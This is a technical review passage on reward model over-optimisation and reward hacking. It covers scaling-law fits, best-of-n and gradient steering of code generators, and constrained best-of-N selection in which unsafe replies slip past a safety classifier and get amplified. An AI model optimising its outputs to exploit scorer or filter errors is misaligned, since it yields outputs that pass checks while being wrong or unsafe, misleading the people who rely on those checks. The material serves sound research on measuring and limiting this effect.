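Measuring true quality with human judges is expensive, because fitting a curve takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as a reply's true quality. The experiment had three steps:

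1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better reply in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for validation.
2. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels.
3. They optimised the language model's replies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

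The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

They measured how far each method had moved the language model by the KL divergence from its original version, and wrote d for the square root of that number. With the original model's average gold score set to zero, the best-fitting curves were

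- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold score and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

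Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

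Best-of-n has a simple formula for KL divergence. Rank all possible replies by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random reply is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected replies. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n, the result is

log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

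For n = 2, this is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. For n = 100, it is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.615 nats. The table adds the gold score that the fitted curve would give with invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

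The peak is at d = 2, or about n = 147. Best-of-n moves a model slowly, so the decline becomes obvious only with a very large number of samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long chat replies. But if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Short programs can also repeat often. If the highest-scoring program makes up a tenth of a generator's samples, the divergence levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the value given by the formula keeps growing.

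### What a better proxy changes

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β makes the gold score peak higher and later. For best-of-n, halving β doubles both the peak gold score and the distance d at which it occurs, so the peak comes at four times the KL divergence.

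More data also helped once proxies had at least about 2,000 comparisons to train on. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter language models, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its replies were better to begin with. If code generators behave the same way, a stronger generator will start from a higher pass rate, but optimising against its scorer will begin to lower that rate at about the same KL divergence.

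GradGuide penalises KL divergence from the generator's proposal, so the most relevant result may be the one on KL penalties. Adding such a penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the model moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

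They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Some changes to a model's output increase divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the output greatly with little divergence. The earlier loop condition example shows both.

### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

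The option with the highest noisy score tends to be worse than its score suggests, even when the scorer is right on average. Suppose ten programs each pass 60% of their tests, and a scorer's predictions are off by random amounts that average zero. The program with the largest overestimate gets selected. It might be predicted to pass 70%, but it still passes only 60%. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

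If the programs differ in quality too, a high score is partly deserved. Let X be true quality and Z the scorer's error, with Z averaging zero. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with proxy score s is

mean of X + (s − mean of X) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, an output that scores 0.2 above average is only 0.1 better than average. Expected quality still rises with s, so this kind of noise shrinks the gain from optimisation but can't turn it into a loss.

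Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, although noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may also give high scores to answers that are far too long. Under this interpretation, noise reduces the initial gain and unfamiliar outputs cause most of the β term, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

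Testing a program scorer on held-out programs of the usual kind reveals its random errors but may miss its errors on strange programs, because the held-out set contains few of the programs that steering could produce.

Fresh labels can address the second problem. Suppose developers split the total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the proxy on new outputs before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

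R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score, with each extra round adding less than the one before. It leaves the α term unchanged, so by this calculation it doesn't recover what is lost to noise.

### The same pattern without a reward model

By 2024, many developers had switched to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on text summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. As KL divergence increased, quality again rose and then fell. The runs with the loosest limits on divergence often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

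The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### When true quality can turn more than once

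Under best-of-n, expected quality depends only on n and on how true quality varies with proxy rank. If r(u) is the average quality at rank u, then

expected quality = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

integrated from 0 to 1. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this structure to argue that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their argument covers any family of methods in which stronger optimisation consistently moves probability toward higher proxy ranks, as best-of-n does.

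The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose each program either passes or fails. In the first column below, only programs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score pass. In the second, the top 0.1% also pass.

| n | Pass rate, one passing band | Pass rate, top 0.1% also pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
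| 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The second column rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases. This assumption may be reasonable for chat, where quality varies by degree, but it is less safe for code. A scorer could rank a few fully correct programs at the top and a much larger group of near misses just below them.

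Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, which uses outputs with known proxy and true scores to find the n at which expected quality stops rising. For code, running tests on a set of calibration problems would supply the true scores. In the second column, though, the method could choose n = 3 and miss the much higher pass rate at n = 5,000.

Errors at the top of the ranking do the most damage. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 replies. When n was about 50 or more, a tuned rule that chose more randomly among the candidates achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

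### Why average accuracy gives limited protection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the decline to ε², the scorer's average squared error on the generator's own samples. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error on selected outputs is at most nε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, their limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good target has two parts. The first shrinks as 1/n, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good output. The second grows as ε√n, because the larger set is also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

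The first part also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the generator already produces good outputs. If correct programs make up a share p of its samples, and the target is to produce only those programs in their existing proportions, the coverage coefficient C is 1/p, so a higher C means poorer coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of the target by at least ¼·ε·√C, however many samples it draws. If ε = 0.1 and 1% of samples are correct, that minimum shortfall is 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale.

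Optimisation can make a faulty program much more common while the KL divergence from the original generator stays small. Suppose the generator gives a faulty program a probability of 0.00001, and the scorer wrongly gives it the maximum score. This mistake adds no more than 0.00001 to the scorer's average squared error. If optimisation raises the program's probability to 0.1 and scales down all other probabilities proportionally, one output in ten is now that faulty program, but the KL divergence is only 0.83 nats.

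The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability and halves it, is about 500 for the same shift. Huang and colleagues use it in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism, which avoids relying heavily on outputs that were originally rare. They prove that more sampling cannot push its performance below a fixed level. They compared it with best-of-n on grade-school mathematics, where answers are simply right or wrong. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single unselected answer from Phi-3-Mini:

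| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, heavy selection was worse than none. With the two strongest, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic method, even though Huang and colleagues tuned only the latter. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks suit best-of-n, because every correct answer is equally good. Programs that must pass every test are similar in this respect.

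### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one for the highest achievable gain. They model replies as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the gain over the original model is at most

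σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

The KL limit depends on √K because the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average when n is large, and best-of-n's KL divergence is then close to log n. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant, and no method can use the data to do better than choosing the best of those. Aouad and colleagues show that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit. Once K is well above log M, increasing it further offers little benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

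They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. About a third of the prompts involved coding. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than that for the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

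Returns to data are therefore small. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise the gain by only 40%. The rule also describes only the peak, while the 2022 curves also give the rate of decline beyond it.

### What should hold for a steered program

It is reasonable to expect steered code to improve and then get worse with more optimisation, because the explanations above depend on an imperfect scorer, not on anything specific to chat. The mathematics results also show that the decline can occur even when the final check is exact. But comparing steered with unsteered programs gives only two points on the curve, so GradGuide's gains don't show how close it is to the peak.

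There is more direct evidence that the effect of steering depends on scorer quality. Shao and colleagues measured how well the scorer's predictions ranked programs by their execution results, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for an unrelated one. The trained scorer reached 0.848 and 0.837 on the two sets of C++ problems. The untrained scorer reached only 0.056 and 0.117, and steering with it was worse than no steering, which matches the case in which output quality falls from the start.

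A high correlation between score and correctness doesn't show how much steering a scorer can withstand. For two of the three methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of summaries had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries. The correlation can also be high across many programs even if the scorer badly overrates a few, and strong optimisation is most likely to find those few.

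### What may not transfer

The fitted constants are the least transferable part of these results. They come from GPT-3-era language models and an artificial gold score, and the location of the peak is very sensitive to them. In the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. Both formulas also fall without limit, whereas the share of tests passed can't go below zero. The 2026 rule does not establish 11 nats as a safe limit for GradGuide, whose scorer learned from about 59,000 labelled programs (log 59,000 is about 11), because the rule is based on the number of comparisons rather than execution results and was not designed to give an exact budget.

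KL divergence also means something different in GradGuide. The chatbot studies compare the probabilities of whole replies before and after optimisation, whereas GradGuide measures how far the token distributions for one program move at one step. In its main experiments, the generator ran at temperature 0, so without steering it would always write the same program. If steering changes even one token, the whole-program divergence is infinite, because the new program had zero probability without steering. If nothing changes, the divergence is zero, and neither value can be placed on the curves above.

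GradGuide's penalty doesn't limit the total distance either. At each step, it measures the correction against the generator's latest proposal, which already reflects tokens chosen under earlier steering. Many small corrections, each with a low penalty, can therefore lead to a program that the generator would hardly ever have written. Gao and colleagues describe a similar contrast in their experiments, where best-of-n always selects from the original model's samples, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the previous one.

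The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. An average curve that peaks at 4 nats therefore doesn't give a stopping point for any particular program.

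The riddle also shows a weakness of using one reward model to judge another. The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may be correlated with those of the proxies. Tests are a stricter measure of the behaviour they cover, and their results change more abruptly. A small flaw usually makes a chat reply only slightly worse, but one wrong operator can make a program fail nearly every test, so the decline for code could be much steeper than the smooth curves suggest.

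Best-of-n can only choose among programs that the generator samples. Shao and colleagues found that best-of-two sampling raised the share of problems solved by 3.1 and 3.5 points, about a tenth of GradGuide's gain. Dream-Coder solved more problems in a single steered attempt than in ten unsteered attempts combined, so best-of-ten could not have matched steering even with a perfect scorer. Gradient steering can reach programs that sampling would rarely find, but it can also favour overrated programs more strongly. Best-of-n makes a rare, overrated program at most n times as likely, while gradient steering has no such cap and follows whatever change raises the predicted score fastest.

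## When the scorer also decides what counts as acceptable

Best-of-n sampling always selects the highest-scoring candidate, even when others already score well. GradGuide instead uses its scorer as a constraint and stops making corrections once the predicted score reaches the threshold τ. The same scorer therefore guides the corrections and determines when the program needs no more.

### What a threshold changes

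A threshold limits over-optimisation because correction stops before reaching the highest scores, where a scorer's worst overestimates tend to occur. But a wrong program that scores above the threshold also gets no further correction.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 decoded programs, of which 400 pass all their tests:

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 380 | 300 |
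| Correct, sent for correction | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong, accepted | 90 | 15 |
| Wrong, sent for correction | 510 | 585 |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 81% | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 sends another 75 wrong programs for correction, along with another 80 correct programs that don't need it. If correction repairs 30% of the wrong programs and breaks 5% of the correct ones, the higher threshold yields a net gain of about 18 correct programs. If correction instead breaks 40% of the correct ones, the result is a net loss of about 10.

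The 81% also overstates how reliable steering would be at the lower threshold. Correction stops as soon as the score reaches τ, so steered programs tend to end up just above it. Of the 155 programs that score between 0.7 and 0.9, only 80 (52%) are correct.

GradGuide can also accept incorrect programs because its scorer predicts the share of tests a program will pass. With τ at 0.9, even a perfect scorer would accept a program that fails one test in ten. Setting τ to 1 would avoid this, but real scorers rarely output exactly 1, so GradGuide would keep editing programs that were already correct.

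Shao and colleagues don't report how often the scorer accepts a wrong program. If the runs are comparable, we can get a rough minimum by taking the number of programs GradGuide left untouched and subtracting the number that pass without steering. By this estimate, GradGuide made no correction to at least 16 of DiffuCoder's 124 failing programs on HumanEval-X (13%) and at least 9 of Dream 7B's 147 (6%).

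GradGuide seems to have rarely broken correct programs. Compared problem by problem with unsteered Dream-Coder, it fixed 49 programs and broke 3 on HumanEval-X, and fixed 124 and broke 4 on MBPP.

### How a few false acceptances can take over

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a chatbot pipeline that uses two learned models to filter and rank replies. The generator draws N independent replies, a safety scorer discards those below a threshold, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring reply from the rest. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean that the chosen reply passes the safety scorer but is unsafe.

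They divide this failure into two stages. In contamination, the safety scorer accepts some unsafe replies. In amplification, the reward model selects those replies more often than random choice would. If 2% of accepted replies are unsafe, a random choice returns an unsafe one 2% of the time, but a reward model that happens to score them higher can return one far more often.

For any reward level t, let G(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and has a reward above t. Let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe sample. Wachi and colleagues prove that

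P(unsafe reply chosen) ≥ (1 − G(t))^N − (1 − G(t) − U(t))^N.

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted reply has a reward above t. The second is the probability that no accepted reply, safe or unsafe, has a reward above t. The difference is the probability that only unsafe accepted replies exceed t, in which case the reward model must pick one of them.

Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the safety scorer and have a higher reward than every safe reply. If t is the highest reward of any safe reply, G(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N. This is 0.01 for one sample, 0.10 for 10, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500.

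Wrong replies can be selected most often if they are more common than good ones at extremely high rewards, even if some good replies outscore them. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of samples were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the safety scorer correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe replies had lower true quality (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. The share of returned replies that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, that share fell to zero by N = 32. Drawing more samples is therefore harmful only if the reward model's errors favour the unsafe replies.

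### Why a small average error gives no protection

A scorer's rare mistake barely affects its average error, even if selection makes that mistake common among the chosen outputs. This is true of ordinary best-of-n, and it remains true when a threshold is added. Wachi and colleagues prove it with a generator that has only two possible outputs, and the same construction works for code.

Suppose a generator writes a correct program 99% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. The scorer gives the correct program 1.0 and the wrong one 0.9, which just reaches the threshold for acceptance. Its average error is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, about an eighth of that of GradGuide's scorer on HumanEval-X. If a second model chooses among the accepted programs and rates the wrong one even slightly higher, the program it chooses from 100 samples is wrong 63% of the time.

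Making the mistake rarer only means that it takes more samples before failure becomes likely. If the generator writes the wrong program once in 10,000 samples, the scorer's average error falls to 0.00009, but drawing about 46,000 samples still gives a 99% chance of returning that program.

### What the χ² bound secures

Wachi and colleagues also show how to limit amplification. Let κ be the unsafe share of the accepted set, weighted by how often the generator produces each reply. Let χ² measure how far the final choice departs from simply drawing at random from that set. It is the chi-squared divergence that Huang and colleagues use, without the halving. The probability of returning an unsafe reply is then at most

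κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

With κ = 0.02 and χ² = 1, the bound is 0.16. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more can't push the risk above 16% as long as χ² stays at 1. But the accepted set still contains unsafe replies, so the method returns one 2% of the time even when χ² is zero. If κ is 0.2, the bound at χ² = 1 rises to 0.60.

A second inequality limits κ itself to at most the safety scorer's mean squared error divided by q · b², where b is the threshold and q is the share of samples accepted. An error of 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 and an acceptance share of 0.4 give a limit of about 3%. The limit holds because an unsafe reply has a true value of 0, so accepting it requires an error of at least b. This reasoning doesn't apply to GradGuide's scorer, because a program that passes 90% of its tests has a true value of 0.9, so the scorer can accept it without error.

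To keep χ² small, Wachi and colleagues choose among accepted replies at random, with weights that rise with the reward but can't exceed a fixed limit. In the simulation, this held the unsafe share at around 2% for every N.

### What happened with real language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and drew 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, accepted replies it scored at 0.95 or higher. One of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, then chose among the accepted replies, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench project judged whether the chosen reply was unsafe.

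| Reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe reply available | Unsafe reply outranked safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the N = 256 result by cause. The replies, the safety filter and the HarmBench labels were the same in both rows, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the accepted replies. Beaver's highest scores went disproportionately to unsafe replies, while Skywork's went disproportionately to safe ones. With a different safety filter, ShieldGemma, Beaver's unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

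These increases are far smaller than in the simulation, so near-certain failure is possible but not typical. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so the comparison between reward models is more reliable than the exact rates. The cautious selection method didn't always help. With Skywork, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-ranked reply, because it relied less on a ranking that favoured safe replies.

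### How far the argument applies to code

| Chatbot pipeline | Steered code generation | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scorer and its threshold | Correctness scorer and τ | Closely |
| Reply is truly safe | Program does what the problem requires | Closely, though tests check this only in part |
| Reward model chooses among accepted replies | Any later choice among accepted programs, such as the fastest or shortest | Only if there is a later choice |
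| N independent samples | Successive gradient steps and remasked regions | Loosely, because each depends on earlier ones |

Contamination also affects GradGuide, because it can accept a wrong program and stop. A single run returns only one program, so there is no later selection to amplify the contamination. Amplification could occur if a developer ran GradGuide many times and kept the shortest accepted program, because a program that skips a necessary check is often shorter than a correct one.

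The probabilities for N = 100 and N = 500 don't apply to steering, because they are calculated for independent samples from the same distribution, whereas steering uses the scorer's gradient to produce the next draft. Wachi and colleagues exclude such methods from their theorems. They suggest that repeated steering toward high scores might amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they didn't test this. The χ² bound doesn't require independent samples, but GradGuide doesn't limit χ² over whole programs.

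Remasking is closer to another familiar procedure, in which a developer keeps generating programs until one passes a check.

### When the tests are imperfect too

Running unit tests instead of a scorer avoids the proxy gap as defined earlier, because the tests produce the execution result directly. But a wrong program can pass a weak set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this sets an upper limit on what repeated sampling can achieve.

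Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the probability that one sample is correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. After up to N independent samples, the probability of returning a correct program is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the tests accept at least one program, and a/s is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose 10% of samples are correct and always pass, and 5% of the wrong ones also pass. Then a is 0.10, s is 0.145, and the success rate is 10% for one sample, 55% for ten and 69% for a hundred. More samples cannot raise it above a/s, which is about 69%. With perfect tests, the success rate for a hundred samples would be almost 100%.

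Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling by accepting programs that passed HumanEval's original tests and then checking them with a much larger set. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Even with unlimited samples, some weaker models couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

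Allowing more attempts can also make the overall result worse if wrong programs do enough harm. Easy problems yield a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as four times as bad as a correct one is good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown.

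A test suite can accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model writes them. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. For example, if a weak model solves 5 problems in 100 and a strong one solves 90, Iyengar's rates imply that about 22% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

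### Choosing where to set the threshold

The best threshold also depends on what happens after a rejection. Iyengar examined a language model that judged proposed fixes to real software on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. GradGuide edits a rejected draft instead of discarding it, so a false rejection should do less harm.

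A threshold that suits one generator may be too lenient for another. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on mathematics problems and found that 16 of them accepted wrong answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Steering also changes a generator's output, so a threshold chosen on unsteered programs may not suit steered ones.

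When a system picks the top-scoring candidate instead of applying a threshold, its accuracy depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct, rather than on the average accuracy of all accepted answers. In Iyengar's data, choosing by one combined score gave correct answers 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the combined score reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

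### Weak labels and stronger tests

Imperfect tests can affect a learned scorer before steering begins. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests reject 81.52% of wrong solutions, so about 18% pass. In the training data for GradGuide's scorer, a wrong program that passed all these tests was labelled 1.0, so the scorer was trained to accept it. The share of mislabelled programs is unknown and may differ from 18%, because programs written by the small diffusion models may contain more obvious faults than the solutions in that comparison.

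Extra tests can catch many of these errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests to 257 problems, which reduced the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that tests added by the *SWE-ABS* (2026) project rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted software fixes.

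Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. The SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that those for 53 of 500 tasks depended on details of one reference solution. The team revised or removed these tests before counting the rejections.

### Mistakes that the generator and the checker share

If a model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading sentence to programming problems without changing the hidden tests that decided the final grade. Models wrote 64 candidate programs for each problem and tests for choosing among them.

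For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the misleading sentence reduced the share of problems with at least one correct candidate from 90.5% to 84.0%. The share of problems where the selected program was correct fell about twice as far, from 85.8% to 72.0%. The model also wrote fewer tests that could expose the false assumption. Selection missed fewer correct programs when the candidates stayed the same and the misleading sentence was removed only from the test writer's instructions.

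GradGuide's scorer and generator receive the same problem description and, in Dream's case, come from related models. They may therefore misinterpret it in some of the same ways, though training the scorer on execution results should partly correct this. Shao and colleagues don't measure whether the scorer is more likely to accept the mistakes its generators make most often.

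## What happens when gradient steering pushes harder

Gradient steering can reach overrated programs that best-of-n sampling would almost never draw. It pushes harder with more or larger gradient steps, or with a weaker penalty for leaving the generator's proposal.

### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose the scorer badly overrates a faulty program that has an unusual token at 20 positions, each with a probability of 0.1. If the positions are independent, the generator has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing all 20 tokens, so even 60,000 samples are almost certain to miss the program. Steering can reach it by raising each token's probability to just over 0.5, after which argmax picks all 20. The KL divergence from this change is about 0.51 nats per token, or 10.2 nats in total, roughly the same as from choosing the best of 60,000 samples. Two methods with similar KL divergence can therefore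 differ greatly in which programs they can reach.

Gradient steering can also combine many changes that are each too small to matter. Suppose a program has 512 tokens, each with an embedding of 1,000 numbers, and changing any one number by 0.001 changes the score by a millionth. If all 512,000 numbers change by 0.001 in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by 0.0007. If every change follows the gradient, the score rises by 0.51. Researchers call inputs built this way adversarial examples.

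Token steering has less freedom than this, because it can only blend the embeddings of real tokens. The softmax step adds some protection too. GradGuide and EntRGi both adjust the unrestricted numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, and the score's slope with respect to the number for token v is

x(v) · (g(v) − ḡ).

Here x(v) is the token's probability, g(v) is the score's slope with respect to that probability, and ḡ is the probability-weighted average of those slopes. If two tokens have the same advantage over the average, but one has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.000001, the first gets a push 100,000 times as strong. Plain gradient steps therefore favour tokens that were already fairly likely. Some optimisers rescale every slope to a similar size, which would remove much of this protection against unlikely tokens. Shao and colleagues don't say which optimiser GradGuide uses.

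Decoding also discards small changes that leave the most probable token at every position the same. But if a few tokens change, the decoded program may keep the high score without being better, which widens the proxy gap.

### One to five gradient steps on chat prompts

Tejaswi and colleagues varied the strength of steering by making one to five gradient updates at each of 128 denoising steps, or 128 to 640 per reply. The generator committed one token per step. Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model a mixture of averaged embeddings and sampled tokens. They used the same three reward models and prompt collections as in their comparison of scorer inputs, and the same outside judge, which rates replies from 1 to 5.

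The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model are below, with the reward taken from the best of four replies:

| Updates per step | JudgeBench reward | Judge | RM-Bench reward | Judge | RewardBench 2 reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 3.99 | 5.05 | 4.09 | 3.74 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 3.98 | 5.44 | 4.09 | 4.07 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 4.03 | 5.86 | 4.12 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 3.95 | 6.06 | 4.14 | 4.55 | 4.30 |
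| 5 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 5.71 | 4.05 | 4.90 | 4.29 |

On JudgeBench, the reward rises from 2.34 to 2.98 between one and four updates, while the judge's rating peaks at 4.03 with three updates and drops to 3.95 with four, as we would expect from over-optimisation. But the drop of 0.08 is about the size of its own standard error (roughly 0.07), and the rating recovers to 4.00 at five updates. In each of the nine combinations of reward model and prompt collection, the judge's highest and lowest ratings differ by 0.10 or less. These changes are too small to support Tejaswi and colleagues' statement that the judge's score "collapses" beyond four updates.

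The paper also gives two different ratings for what appears to be the same setting. With three updates per step and the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge's rating on RM-Bench is 4.12 in this sweep and 4.04 in the main comparison. Tejaswi and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is as large as most of the changes within the sweep.

The best evidence of a decline comes from RM-Bench, where the judge's rating fell between four and five updates with all three reward models, by 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. Chance is less likely to explain a drop in all three, although the runs used the same prompt collection and this is the most striking of the twelve steps in the sweep. However, the reward also fell with two of the models, which over-optimisation wouldn't explain. The updates may have overshot, moving the probabilities so far that the gradient was no longer reliable.

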